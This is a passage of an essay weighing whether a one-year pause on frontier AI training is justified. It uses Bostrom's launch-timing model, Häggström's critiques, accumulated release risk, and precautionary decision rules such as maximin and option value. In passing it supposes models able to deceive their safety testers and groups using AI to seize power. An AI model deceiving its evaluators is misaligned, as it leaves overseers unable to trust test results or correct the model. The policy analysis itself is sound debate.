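The best moment to launch comes when waiting a little longer would gain as much as it would lose. Let p be the risk at that moment. Waiting reduces the risk at the rate r × p. It also costs lives at the rate m0, but a share p of the people who die would have been killed by the launch anyway, so the real loss is m0 × (1 − p). People also get to live their ordinary lives while they wait, a small benefit worth m1 when measured against the 1,400 years at stake. Setting r × p + m1 equal to m0 × (1 − p) gives

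p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

If today's risk (p0) is below this limit (p), people now alive do best if the launch happens immediately. If it is above the limit, they do best to wait until it falls to the limit, which takes ln(p0 ÷ p) ÷ r years, where r is the rate at which the risk falls. When r is zero, the limit is again 97%, so that famous figure is correct only if waiting would not make the launch safer.

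Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die each year, or roughly 560,000 a day. His own figure is 170,000 a day, or 0.76% a year. The two differ because most people are fairly young and death rates rise steeply with age. A constant 2.5% gets the average remaining lifespan right but more than triples the number of deaths in the next few years.

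The table gives the limit under both death rates, along with the best wait if the risk starts at 20%.

| Yearly cut in risk | Limit at 2.5% death rate | Best wait at 2.5% | Limit at 0.76% death rate | Best wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 39% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 6% | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 1.0% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.3% | 1.8 years |
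| 99% | 0.5% | 9 months | 0.15% | 13 months |

Bostrom points out that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If researchers can cut the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. At 99% a year, they finish most of the work within months. Progress between these extremes favours the longest waits, because each extra year still reduces the risk by a worthwhile amount.

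Using today's death rate makes the biggest difference in the middling case, where the risk falls by a tenth each year. The highest risk at which an immediate launch is best drops from 19% to 6%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to eleven years. Eleven years is a little too long, because the model counts only people alive now, and their death rate will rise as they age. If that rate reached 1% by the launch, the best wait would be just under nine years. The apparent reason to hurry in this case therefore comes mostly from assuming too high a death rate.

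Bostrom adds refinements that can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. One is discounting, which means counting a year of life for less the further off it is. In Bostrom's tables, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5% give best waits of 10.4, 11.3 and 12.5 years. The wait grows because discounting shrinks the value of centuries of extra life, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. But if life after success would be twice as good as life now, the waits become 7.7, 6.7 and 5.7 years. Higher discount rates then shorten the wait, since every year of waiting is another year of the worse life.

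A better quality of life can justify only so much risk. At a 3% discount rate, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above 34%, because a somewhat later launch would be more likely to reach that future. Today's death rate also makes less difference once the model includes discounting and quality of life, because discounting then accounts for much of the cost of waiting. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, it lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to about 11 when the risk starts at 50%.

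Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Including this preference moderately lengthens the waits.

He also doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Before anyone has built AGI, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then several slower years. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, it is even best to speed up the early stage so that the burst of safety progress comes sooner.

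This is a problem for the one-year delay, which would stop companies from building the systems that researchers would learn most from studying. But if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from today's models, the burst has partly begun, and a year of delay now would be more useful than Bostrom's description of the early stage suggests.

### The price of one year

The 62 million people who will die during the one-year delay make up 0.76% of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points for the expected number of lives saved to equal the number lost.

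The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the 62 million would have died in a catastrophe anyway. If the risk starts at 20%, a year's delay must cut it by about 0.61 percentage points to break even on lives. Safety research that removes a tenth of the risk in that year would cut it by two points, more than three times the required amount. If the risk starts at 5%, the same research would cut it by half a point, less than the required 0.73, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could support the delay on these grounds only if a year of work removed about three quarters of that risk.

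The starting risk therefore matters as much as the speed of safety research, and estimates of that risk differ greatly. Two people could agree on the proportion by which a year of research would reduce the risk and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to delay.

Several of the assumptions overstate the harm of the delay. If cures eventually reached only half the world, the harm would halve, and so would the reduction in risk needed to offset it. The same would happen if researchers kept improving their methods during the year, so that superintelligence arrived only six months late. If both were true, the delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.19 points.

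The calculation also treats a death at 85 as equal to a death at 25. This is reasonable if superintelligence would make old people young again, since a person who died at either age would lose 1,400 years. But if it cured diseases without reversing ageing, the people who died during the delay would lose far less time than the average extinction victim. If they lost ten years each and the average extinction victim lost 40, a cut of about 0.19 points would again be enough.

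Bostrom rejects the view that even a rejuvenated 85-year-old would have less to lose because a person has had a full life by about 70. He argues that old age seems less valuable now mainly because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even in present conditions, many old people don't see their remaining time as less valuable. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

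Delay would harm some people more than others. Old and sick people are the most likely to die while they wait, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. Many philosophers and economists give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. But his argument assumes that poor people would share in the benefits. If the treatments went mainly to the rich for the first few decades, poor people would take the same risk of extinction for a much smaller benefit.

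Delay gets harder to justify with each year. Every further year means roughly another 62 million deaths, while the gain shrinks because there is less risk left to remove. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, one more year of delay is no longer justified after about a decade.

### What the count leaves out

The count of lives excludes everyone not yet born. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this startling from an author whose earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future. It is less of a reversal than he suggests, since the 2003 paper had already noted that a person-affecting view favours speed. But he is right that leaving out future people changes the answer enormously.

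A simple adjustment shows how much. Suppose someone values humanity's whole future at W times the lives of everyone now alive. Extinction then destroys 1 + W times as much as it does on the narrow count, while the deaths during the delay cost the same as before. Leaving other threats aside, the cut in risk that the delay needs is

0.76 ÷ (1 + W) percentage points

If the future matters as much as the present population, W is 1 and the delay is justified if it cuts the risk by 0.38 points, a threshold that falls below 0.08 if the future matters nine times as much. Even without the vast numbers in *Astronomical Waste*, then, giving weight to the future makes the delay much easier to justify than it is on a strict person-affecting view.

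Bostrom replies to such criticism that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any, and governments do spend money on storing nuclear waste safely for centuries.

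On the opposite view, every possible future person counts fully, which makes the 62 million deaths negligible, along with almost any other harm to living people. Many people reject that conclusion as firmly as they reject indifference to extinction. A moderate value of W avoids both, although no theory determines what that value should be.

The person-affecting count also treats a small chance that everyone survives as equal to a certainty that a few do. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that superintelligence would kill. By the same formula, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be worthwhile, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Either the formula needs limits on what people may do to one another, or no one should rely on its 97% figure.

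Häggström's other main objection concerns what people want. Bostrom measures how long and how well people live, but people also want their children to flourish, the world to continue, and perhaps to go on living in a world they understand. Häggström thinks that if anyone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would not say 95% or even 1%. They would find the question absurd. A defender could answer that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls this paternalism, and he objects to it when the price is a high chance of killing everyone. (He also complains that Bostrom ignores consent, which belongs with the question of who may decide.)

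Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, but he thinks it roughly cancels out. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while they might want an earlier one for hers. This is plausible for people who are alive at the same time, but not for unborn descendants, because people now alive can care about them and they can't yet care about anyone.

People's behaviour gives mixed evidence about how much they value extreme longevity. Most societies give little priority to research on ageing, which suggests that people value it less than the model implies. But individuals fight hard to stay alive when they fall ill, and they might want much longer lives if they could stay healthy and keep their friends. Nobody has measured what people would accept after thinking the choice through, so any figure is a guess.

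Medical research may also make progress against ageing without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom gives an example in which everyone becomes confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. People would then be less likely to die during fifty years of safety research than they are now during ten years of waiting. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is decades away. Scientists could also keep using existing AI models to look for treatments during the one-year delay.

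### From a partial model to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the analysis's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer lets readers take away a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Häggström also thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he dreads what policymakers might do with the paper.

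Bostrom answers that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it, and that his earlier papers did the same for the view that counts future people. The title and opening pages state the restriction plainly, but the memorable lines omit it. Bostrom writes without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and unlike Russian roulette. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only one life, whereas a failed launch would also kill the patient's family and prevent later generations from existing. The surgery comparison is apt only for someone who has already decided that future people don't count.

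In the practical half of the paper, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods may keep improving in the meantime, so capability leaps ahead when the pause ends. A pause meant to be temporary may never end, because the same reasons to wait a little longer apply at each new deadline.

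Some of these possibilities lengthen the delay. If a one-year pause had a one-in-ten chance of lasting ten years, its expected length would be 1.9 years, and it would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.76. Others reduce what the delay achieves, or even raise the risk, in which case people would die during the delay for no benefit. That last possibility matters especially to anyone who counts future people, since on their view a small increase in the risk of extinction is far worse than the 62 million deaths.

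Bostrom lists possibilities, though, and doesn't say how likely they are. He mentions only briefly that calls for a pause could also do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research. A fair comparison would also list the side effects of haste.

### When small risks add up

The timing model has a single launch, but companies release new AI models all the time. Each release could carry its own small risk, which raises the question of how much risk is acceptable. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

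Some readers took Aaronson's figure of about 2% as a forecast. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that it was the risk he would accept, not the risk he expected. He then gave a forecast, also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, perhaps from the other disasters he feared, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

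Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the term more broadly, to mean the highest risk of human extinction from AI that a person would tolerate. He starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. Haste looks foolish here because waiting would delay the passengers by only five minutes, but it looks sensible for Bostrom's patient, for whom waiting may be fatal.

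Delay and haste can be compared by counting the lives each would take. If 0.76% of humanity dies each year, a 1% risk of extinction would take as many lives, on average, as about 16 months of ordinary deaths. A person who cares only about people now alive should therefore accept that risk only if it brings a cure for death forward by more than 16 months. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk would kill 8,000 people on average. That is a little over an hour of ordinary deaths, so the same person should accept the risk if it brought the cure forward by a day. Häggström is wary of such calculations because they multiply a very small probability by a very large harm, and he does not think they can settle the matter alone.

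His more important warning is that the risk accumulates with each release. A company that accepts a 2% risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will its competitors. If each release independently carries a 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. The total risk is about 18% after ten releases and passes 50% after 35. To keep the total over 35 releases at 2%, the risk per release could be no more than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

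Treating the releases as independent is a strong assumption, because they might all depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether current training methods will keep more capable AI systems under control. In the extreme case, a safe first release would show that the others were safe too, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But later models are more capable, so a safe release is only weak evidence about the next. A sensible limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole series of releases, with each company's share small enough to leave room for everyone else's.

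Accumulated risk can justify a pause only if the pause makes later releases safer. If companies waited a year and then released the same 35 models with the same 2% risk each, the chance of extinction would still be just over 50%, and the benefits would arrive a year late. If safety research during that year cut the risk of each release from 2% to 1.8%, the total risk would fall from about 51% to 47%. That drop of nearly four percentage points is about five times the 0.76 points required for the delay to break even.

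## Choosing a rule of precaution when time is short

The calculations so far depend on the size of the risk, and people who have thought hard about AI disagree about it. Scott Aaronson put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A year of safety research that removed a tenth of the risk would cut it by 0.2 percentage points on Aaronson's figure and by 5 points on Irving's. The one-year delay has to cut the risk by about 0.76 points to break even on lives, so it would fall short on Aaronson's figure and easily break even on Irving's.

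The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. *‘We simply do not know’* treats AI as a possible case of such uncertainty. Rules of precaution are for cases like this, when people must decide whether to prevent a serious harm before they know how likely it is.

### Weak and strong precaution

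Governments adopted the idea of precaution partly because of cases like asbestos, one of the examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators often disregarded a danger for lack of proof, and by the time the proof came it was too late to prevent severe damage.

The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this rule, an official can't reject the one-year delay merely because nobody has proved that AI could kill everyone, but may still reject it as too costly or unlikely to work.

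Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak version a truism, but a useful one because some people reject it. Nearly a fifth of Americans had recently told pollsters that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks the weak version also rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever knowledge is incomplete. A ministry would be using such a method if it acted only on cost-benefit analyses and refused to start one without an agreed probability. Nobody is close to agreeing on the probability of extinction from AI, so that ministry would take no action on that risk.

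In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a state with a duty to address the risk would still have to decide whether a year's delay is the right way to do it.

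The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against any activity that threatened health or the environment, even if scientists had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. Under this rule, AI companies would have to show that their next model was safe before they trained it. The one-year delay would instead stop a company for a year and then let it proceed, whether or not it had shown that its model was safe.

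Häggström also wants developers to show convincingly that the risk is small, in his case before they release a model. He explains that they can't do so at present because no finite set of tests covers everything that people will do with a model, and the results mean little if the model is able and inclined to deceive its testers. A duty to prove safety would therefore amount to a ban until testing improves, unless governments accepted something short of proof. There is a precedent for accepting less. Physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, and the project went ahead with the first test. In their report, written afterwards, they still called further work "highly desirable".

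Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence, controls. On this scale, the reporting rule that Chan and colleagues propose needs less evidence than the one-year delay.

### Risks on both sides

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he takes to require regulating anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this rule gives no guidance, because regulation also creates risks, which the rule forbids too. Requiring long trials of new drugs protects people from bad drugs but lets others die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. After the Chernobyl disaster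 the Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people, and Sunstein quotes a critic who thought officials should have weighed the resulting anxiety, depression and suicides against the harm from radiation.

This objection applies to the one-year delay. Training more capable models might kill everyone, so the strong principle forbids it. Delaying them might deprive up to 62 million people of their chance of a cure and might give less careful developers the lead, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only when people overlook some of the risks. Someone who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company's systems will think the delay is the cautious choice, while someone with a dying parent may think it reckless.

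Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, replies that the objection tacitly assumes any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and in past cases such as asbestos, most of the danger came from not acting. Randall accepts, though, that a precaution shouldn't leave people facing a greater threat overall.

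His reply works less well for AI than for asbestos. Sixty-two million deaths are a severe and irreversible harm, so a principle limited to such harms still counts against both pausing and not pausing. Limiting it to harms from which humanity could never recover helps, because that covers extinction but not a year of ordinary deaths. But a pause could also backfire in ways that raise the risk of extinction, so people still have to compare that risk with the risk of not pausing.

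KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the comparison is easy because the stakes of over-regulating AI are minuscule beside those of under-regulating it. She is right that the stakes of under-regulating are larger, since extinction would kill about 130 times as many living people as die in a year. But that ratio also gives the 0.76 percentage points by which the delay has to cut the risk, and a badly designed delay could fail to do so. The stakes of over-regulating are minuscule by comparison only if future generations count for a great deal.

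The philosopher Martin Peterson offers a more technical objection. He claims to have proved that every serious version of the principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice and so can't serve as a decision rule. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* calls the argument influential but questions it. Randall points out that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and estimate at least which are more likely, but the principle is for cases in which they can't.

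### When the worst case should decide

One precise rule of precaution is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities. As a general rule it is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

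Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he draws from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them roughly as follows:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee.
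- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Extinction is plainly unacceptable and realistic enough to take seriously. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. The gap between Aaronson's and Irving's estimates shows that the probabilities are unreliable, but someone who thinks the risk lies between 2% and 50% still knows something about its size.

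Of the conditions for using Gardiner's rule, AI fits worst with the one that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Buying house insurance meets this condition because nobody hopes for a great benefit from the money they would save on premiums. Bostrom's argument for speed, however, depends entirely on AI's gains being enormous. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country might care little about those gains, since life without superintelligence is already good. Someone with a fatal illness has more reason to care, because their guaranteed minimum is an early death.

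Maximin also requires an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum. The one-year delay doesn't, because a company could train a fatal model soon after the delay ended. The worst outcome is extinction whether or not companies wait, so maximin gives almost no reason to prefer waiting. A permanent ban would do better under this rule, but nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still cause extinction in a world without superintelligence. If those dangers count as realistic, every option has the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to choose one over another.

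An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs maximin regulation, and argues that a measure is justified if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. That standard is reasonable, but it depends on probabilities, which maximin ignores. Cutting the chance of extinction from 20% to 1% leaves the worst outcome just as bad, so a strict follower of maximin would see no improvement.

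Greg Bognar thinks people can drop maximin. If they have no idea how likely the outcomes are, they can treat them all as equally likely and choose the option with the highest expected value. He argues that this gives the same answers as maximin wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. But the probabilities then depend on how someone lists the outcomes. Listing "extinction" and "survival" gives extinction a 50% chance. Splitting survival into "prosperity", "stagnation" and "oppression" reduces that to 25%. Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of mistake the tuxedo fallacy because it treats the world as a casino with known odds.

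A better approach gives the worst outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views of this kind and argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the attempt to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong and looks instead at practices in navigation. For example, a captain who doesn't trust the chart can slow down and measure the depth, which takes a little time and shows whether it is safe to go on.

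### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of this kind of caution in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that someone wants to develop. People may learn later that it was worth more in its natural state, and by then they can't undo what they have built. If they leave it alone, they can still develop it later. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, called option value, which comes from keeping the choice open until more is known. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this out. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently reached a similar result, showing that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often. Neither result assumes that people dislike risk.

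Suppose that training a new model has an 80% chance of a good outcome worth +100 and a 20% chance of a disaster worth −300. Training now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

A year's delay in itself lowers the expected value by 10. If the company learns for certain in that year which case holds, it trains the model only in the good case, and waiting is worth 80 − 10, or 70. If it can detect only half the bad cases, a 10% chance of disaster remains, and waiting is worth 80 − 30 − 10, or 40. If it learns nothing, it makes the same gamble a year late, and waiting is worth 10.

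More generally, if the year reveals a share d of the bad cases, waiting is worth 10 + 60d, which is better than training now if d is more than one sixth. False alarms raise this threshold. If the year reveals half the bad cases but also leads the company to abandon a tenth of the good ones, waiting is worth 32 instead of 40.

Waiting is valuable here only because the disaster is irreversible. If the company could switch off a bad model in time, reducing the loss from 300 to 30, training now would be worth 74, more than the 70 from waiting for perfect information. People develop most technologies this way, by trying them and fixing what goes wrong.

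The example also shows how the rules of precaution differ. The table adds the option of never training the model, valued at zero. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and the minimax regret rule favours the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The last column gives the bad case extra weight by squaring the chance of the good case, so an 80% chance of the good case counts as 64% and the 20% chance of disaster counts as 36%.

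| Option | Good case | Bad case | Expected value | Largest regret | Value with extra weight on the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 100 | −300 | 20 | 300 | −44 |
| Wait and learn everything | 90 | −10 | 70 | 10 | 54 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then train | 90 | −310 | 10 | 310 | −54 |
| Never train | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Maximin favours never training, because zero is the best of the worst outcomes. All the other rules favour waiting if it would reveal everything. If waiting would reveal nothing, expected value favours training now, and the more cautious rules favour never training.

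The case for waiting therefore depends on learning. People might learn that a model would be dangerous or, as in Bostrom's timing model, how to make it safer. In the example, safety research that lowered the chance of disaster by more than 2.5 percentage points would justify the year's delay, even if nobody could tell in advance which case held.

It is hard to say how much researchers would learn from a one-year delay. Amodei thinks they can learn a good deal about deception and loss of control from today's models. Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Irving is less encouraging, because although the AI companies have plausible safety plans, all the evidence for them comes from models that are still subhuman in important respects, and the plans may not work for superintelligence. Nobody could train a model closer to superintelligence during the delay, so researchers might find many of the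 faults in existing models and still be unable to tell whether later models would be safe. The delay would be a better precaution if it included a research programme and gave outside researchers access to the companies' best models.

### When the warning would come too late

Irving wants companies to pause training now while researchers study, even though he expects the deepest disagreements about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, which may suggest that researchers would learn little from the wait. He objects to governments waiting to act while companies keep training. A government that puts off its decision until the experts agree risks losing its options, because the companies may meanwhile do something that nobody can reverse.

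Urgency can justify precaution when governments need more time to respond than clear evidence would give them. If clear evidence of danger would appear six months before a disaster, but governments need two years to negotiate and enforce an agreement, they would have to start eighteen months before they had that evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this problem the evidence dilemma, because anyone who waits for certainty about an intelligence explosion will be too late to prepare for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, similarly wants governments to act instead of waiting for another warning shot.

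The evidence dilemma supports measures with small downsides more strongly than measures with large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation has little downside if no explosion comes, and this is true of training civil servants to use AI or agreeing on what would count as the start of an explosion. A year without more capable models has a much larger downside. Supporters of such a pause need to show both that a later warning would come too late and that the year would be used well.

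Urgency distorts precaution when it takes away the time to learn. A government in a hurry might impose the delay with no plan for research, so that companies learn nothing during the year. In the example above, that makes waiting worth only 10, half as much as training now. It might also treat the first alarming test result as final and leave no time to check whether it was a false alarm.

Urgency also distorts precaution when the feared harm is so large that any drastic measure looks cautious. If avoiding extinction is all that matters, a permanent worldwide ban seems cautious, but so does a crash programme to build superintelligence before a less careful rival does. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) uses the language of precaution to argue against pausing. It argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction,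 and that now may be the best chance to build it. Its reason is that progress depends on a huge flow of investment, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump that would be hard to reverse.

KatjaGrace finds the fear of a permanent stop almost crazy. She compares it to refusing water when you are on fire because you might never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it.

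For a one-year delay, KatjaGrace has the better argument. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the chips, the methods and most of the researchers would still be there at the end. Investors might leave, but other investors could come back later, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. A long slump could still cost hundreds of millions of lives on Bostrom's assumptions, so anyone estimating the cost of the delay should include some chance of one. (Whether a large enough danger could excuse breaking moral prohibitions is a separate question.)

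### Tiny chances of vast harm

A different problem arises when the harm is vast but its probability is tiny. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, just as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He thinks the chance from crossing a street is greater than 10⁻³⁰, a probability so small that people would normally ignore it.

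Expected value can make even such a number decisive. Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. His larger estimates include people living in other galaxies and minds running on computers, and with some of these a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Taken literally, the calculation would rule out even ordinary acts such as crossing a street. The problem resembles Pascal's Wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is supposed to outweigh everything on Earth.

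Acting on tiny probabilities also makes precaution arbitrary, because there is always some chance that the precaution itself will cause a catastrophe. The one-year delay might, by some unlikely chain of events, start a nuclear war. If the stakes are vast on both sides, the choice depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, which nobody can tell.

The obvious solution is to ignore any risk below some limit, such as one in a million. The limit has to apply to a whole series of actions, as it did for releases of AI models, because a million independent risks of that size add up to a 63% chance of disaster. Philosophers have not agreed on a better solution, and Häggström doesn't claim to have one.

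Estimates like Irving's don't raise this problem. Häggström also puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, and people take such odds seriously in ordinary life, as they do the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette. A 10% risk of extinction amounts to 820 million expected deaths among people now alive, so the argument for precaution doesn't depend on a vast future population. Häggström now considers future generations an impractical detour in this debate, since AI might kill everyone alive by 2030.

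These estimates may be little better than guesses, but that doesn't make the risk tiny. Someone who gives Irving a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, still ends up with a risk of 5%. To get it down to one in 100,000, that person would have to be 99.998% sure that Irving was wrong, and few people can justify such confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

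A precaution's effect on a serious risk must itself be large enough to take seriously. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. That reduction is small, but researchers could at least debate whether a programme would achieve it. They could also debate whether the delay would achieve the 0.76-point reduction needed to justify it when only living people are counted. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a one-in-a-billion reduction would justify the delay, but that is too small to debate in this way because almost anything might change the risk by that much, in either direction.

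### Which decisions can wait

Option value is a reason to leave decisions to people who will know more. If superintelligence arrives and does what people want, those people will have an extremely good adviser. Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse might conclude that only AI safety needs work today, because a superintelligence that turns against people would leave them no chance to deal with the other problems, and one that doesn't could solve those problems for them.

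MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for new drugs by hand today will make little difference afterward. They also think most work on nanotechnology can wait, because the technology will probably arrive late in the explosion. But they give several reasons why other decisions can't wait.

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. Superintelligence would then not help restore the balance of power, because the same group would control it. AI that floods public debate with persuasive falsehoods could also arrive before AI that helps people deal with them.

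The chance to solve other problems comes before the problems themselves. The rules governments are now setting on autonomous weapons could affect how many of these weapons countries build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Treaties and new institutions also take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers are. Politicians and company chiefs hold their posts for years, so voters and boards may well choose the people in charge during an intelligence explosion before it begins.

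Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to share power and benefits if they get there first. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them, because the first share meets its most important needs. If the value of resources were proportional to the square root of their amount, the guarantee would be worth more than twice as much as the gamble. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, but those who learn that they stand to gain from AI will resist limits that would prevent it.

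The one-year delay would give governments time for these early decisions, but it could also make the explosion faster when it came. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier could spread it over a longer period. If researchers improve AI software now, there will be less room for sudden improvement later, and a shortage of computing power will stop the feedback loop sooner. A delay could instead compress the explosion, producing the leap in capability that Bostrom fears when a pause ends. A rule that stopped only the training runs would leave that danger in place, while one that also limited the build-up of computing power would reduce it but cost more.

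The decision on whether to delay for a second year can wait until the end of the first, when people will know more. But the rule for what evidence would end or extend the delay needs to be settled sooner. Before the delay starts, each company can judge such a rule without knowing which rivals the results will favour. By the end of the year, a company whose next model is ready to train will want a rule that lets it begin.

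## Which moral limits still hold in an emergency

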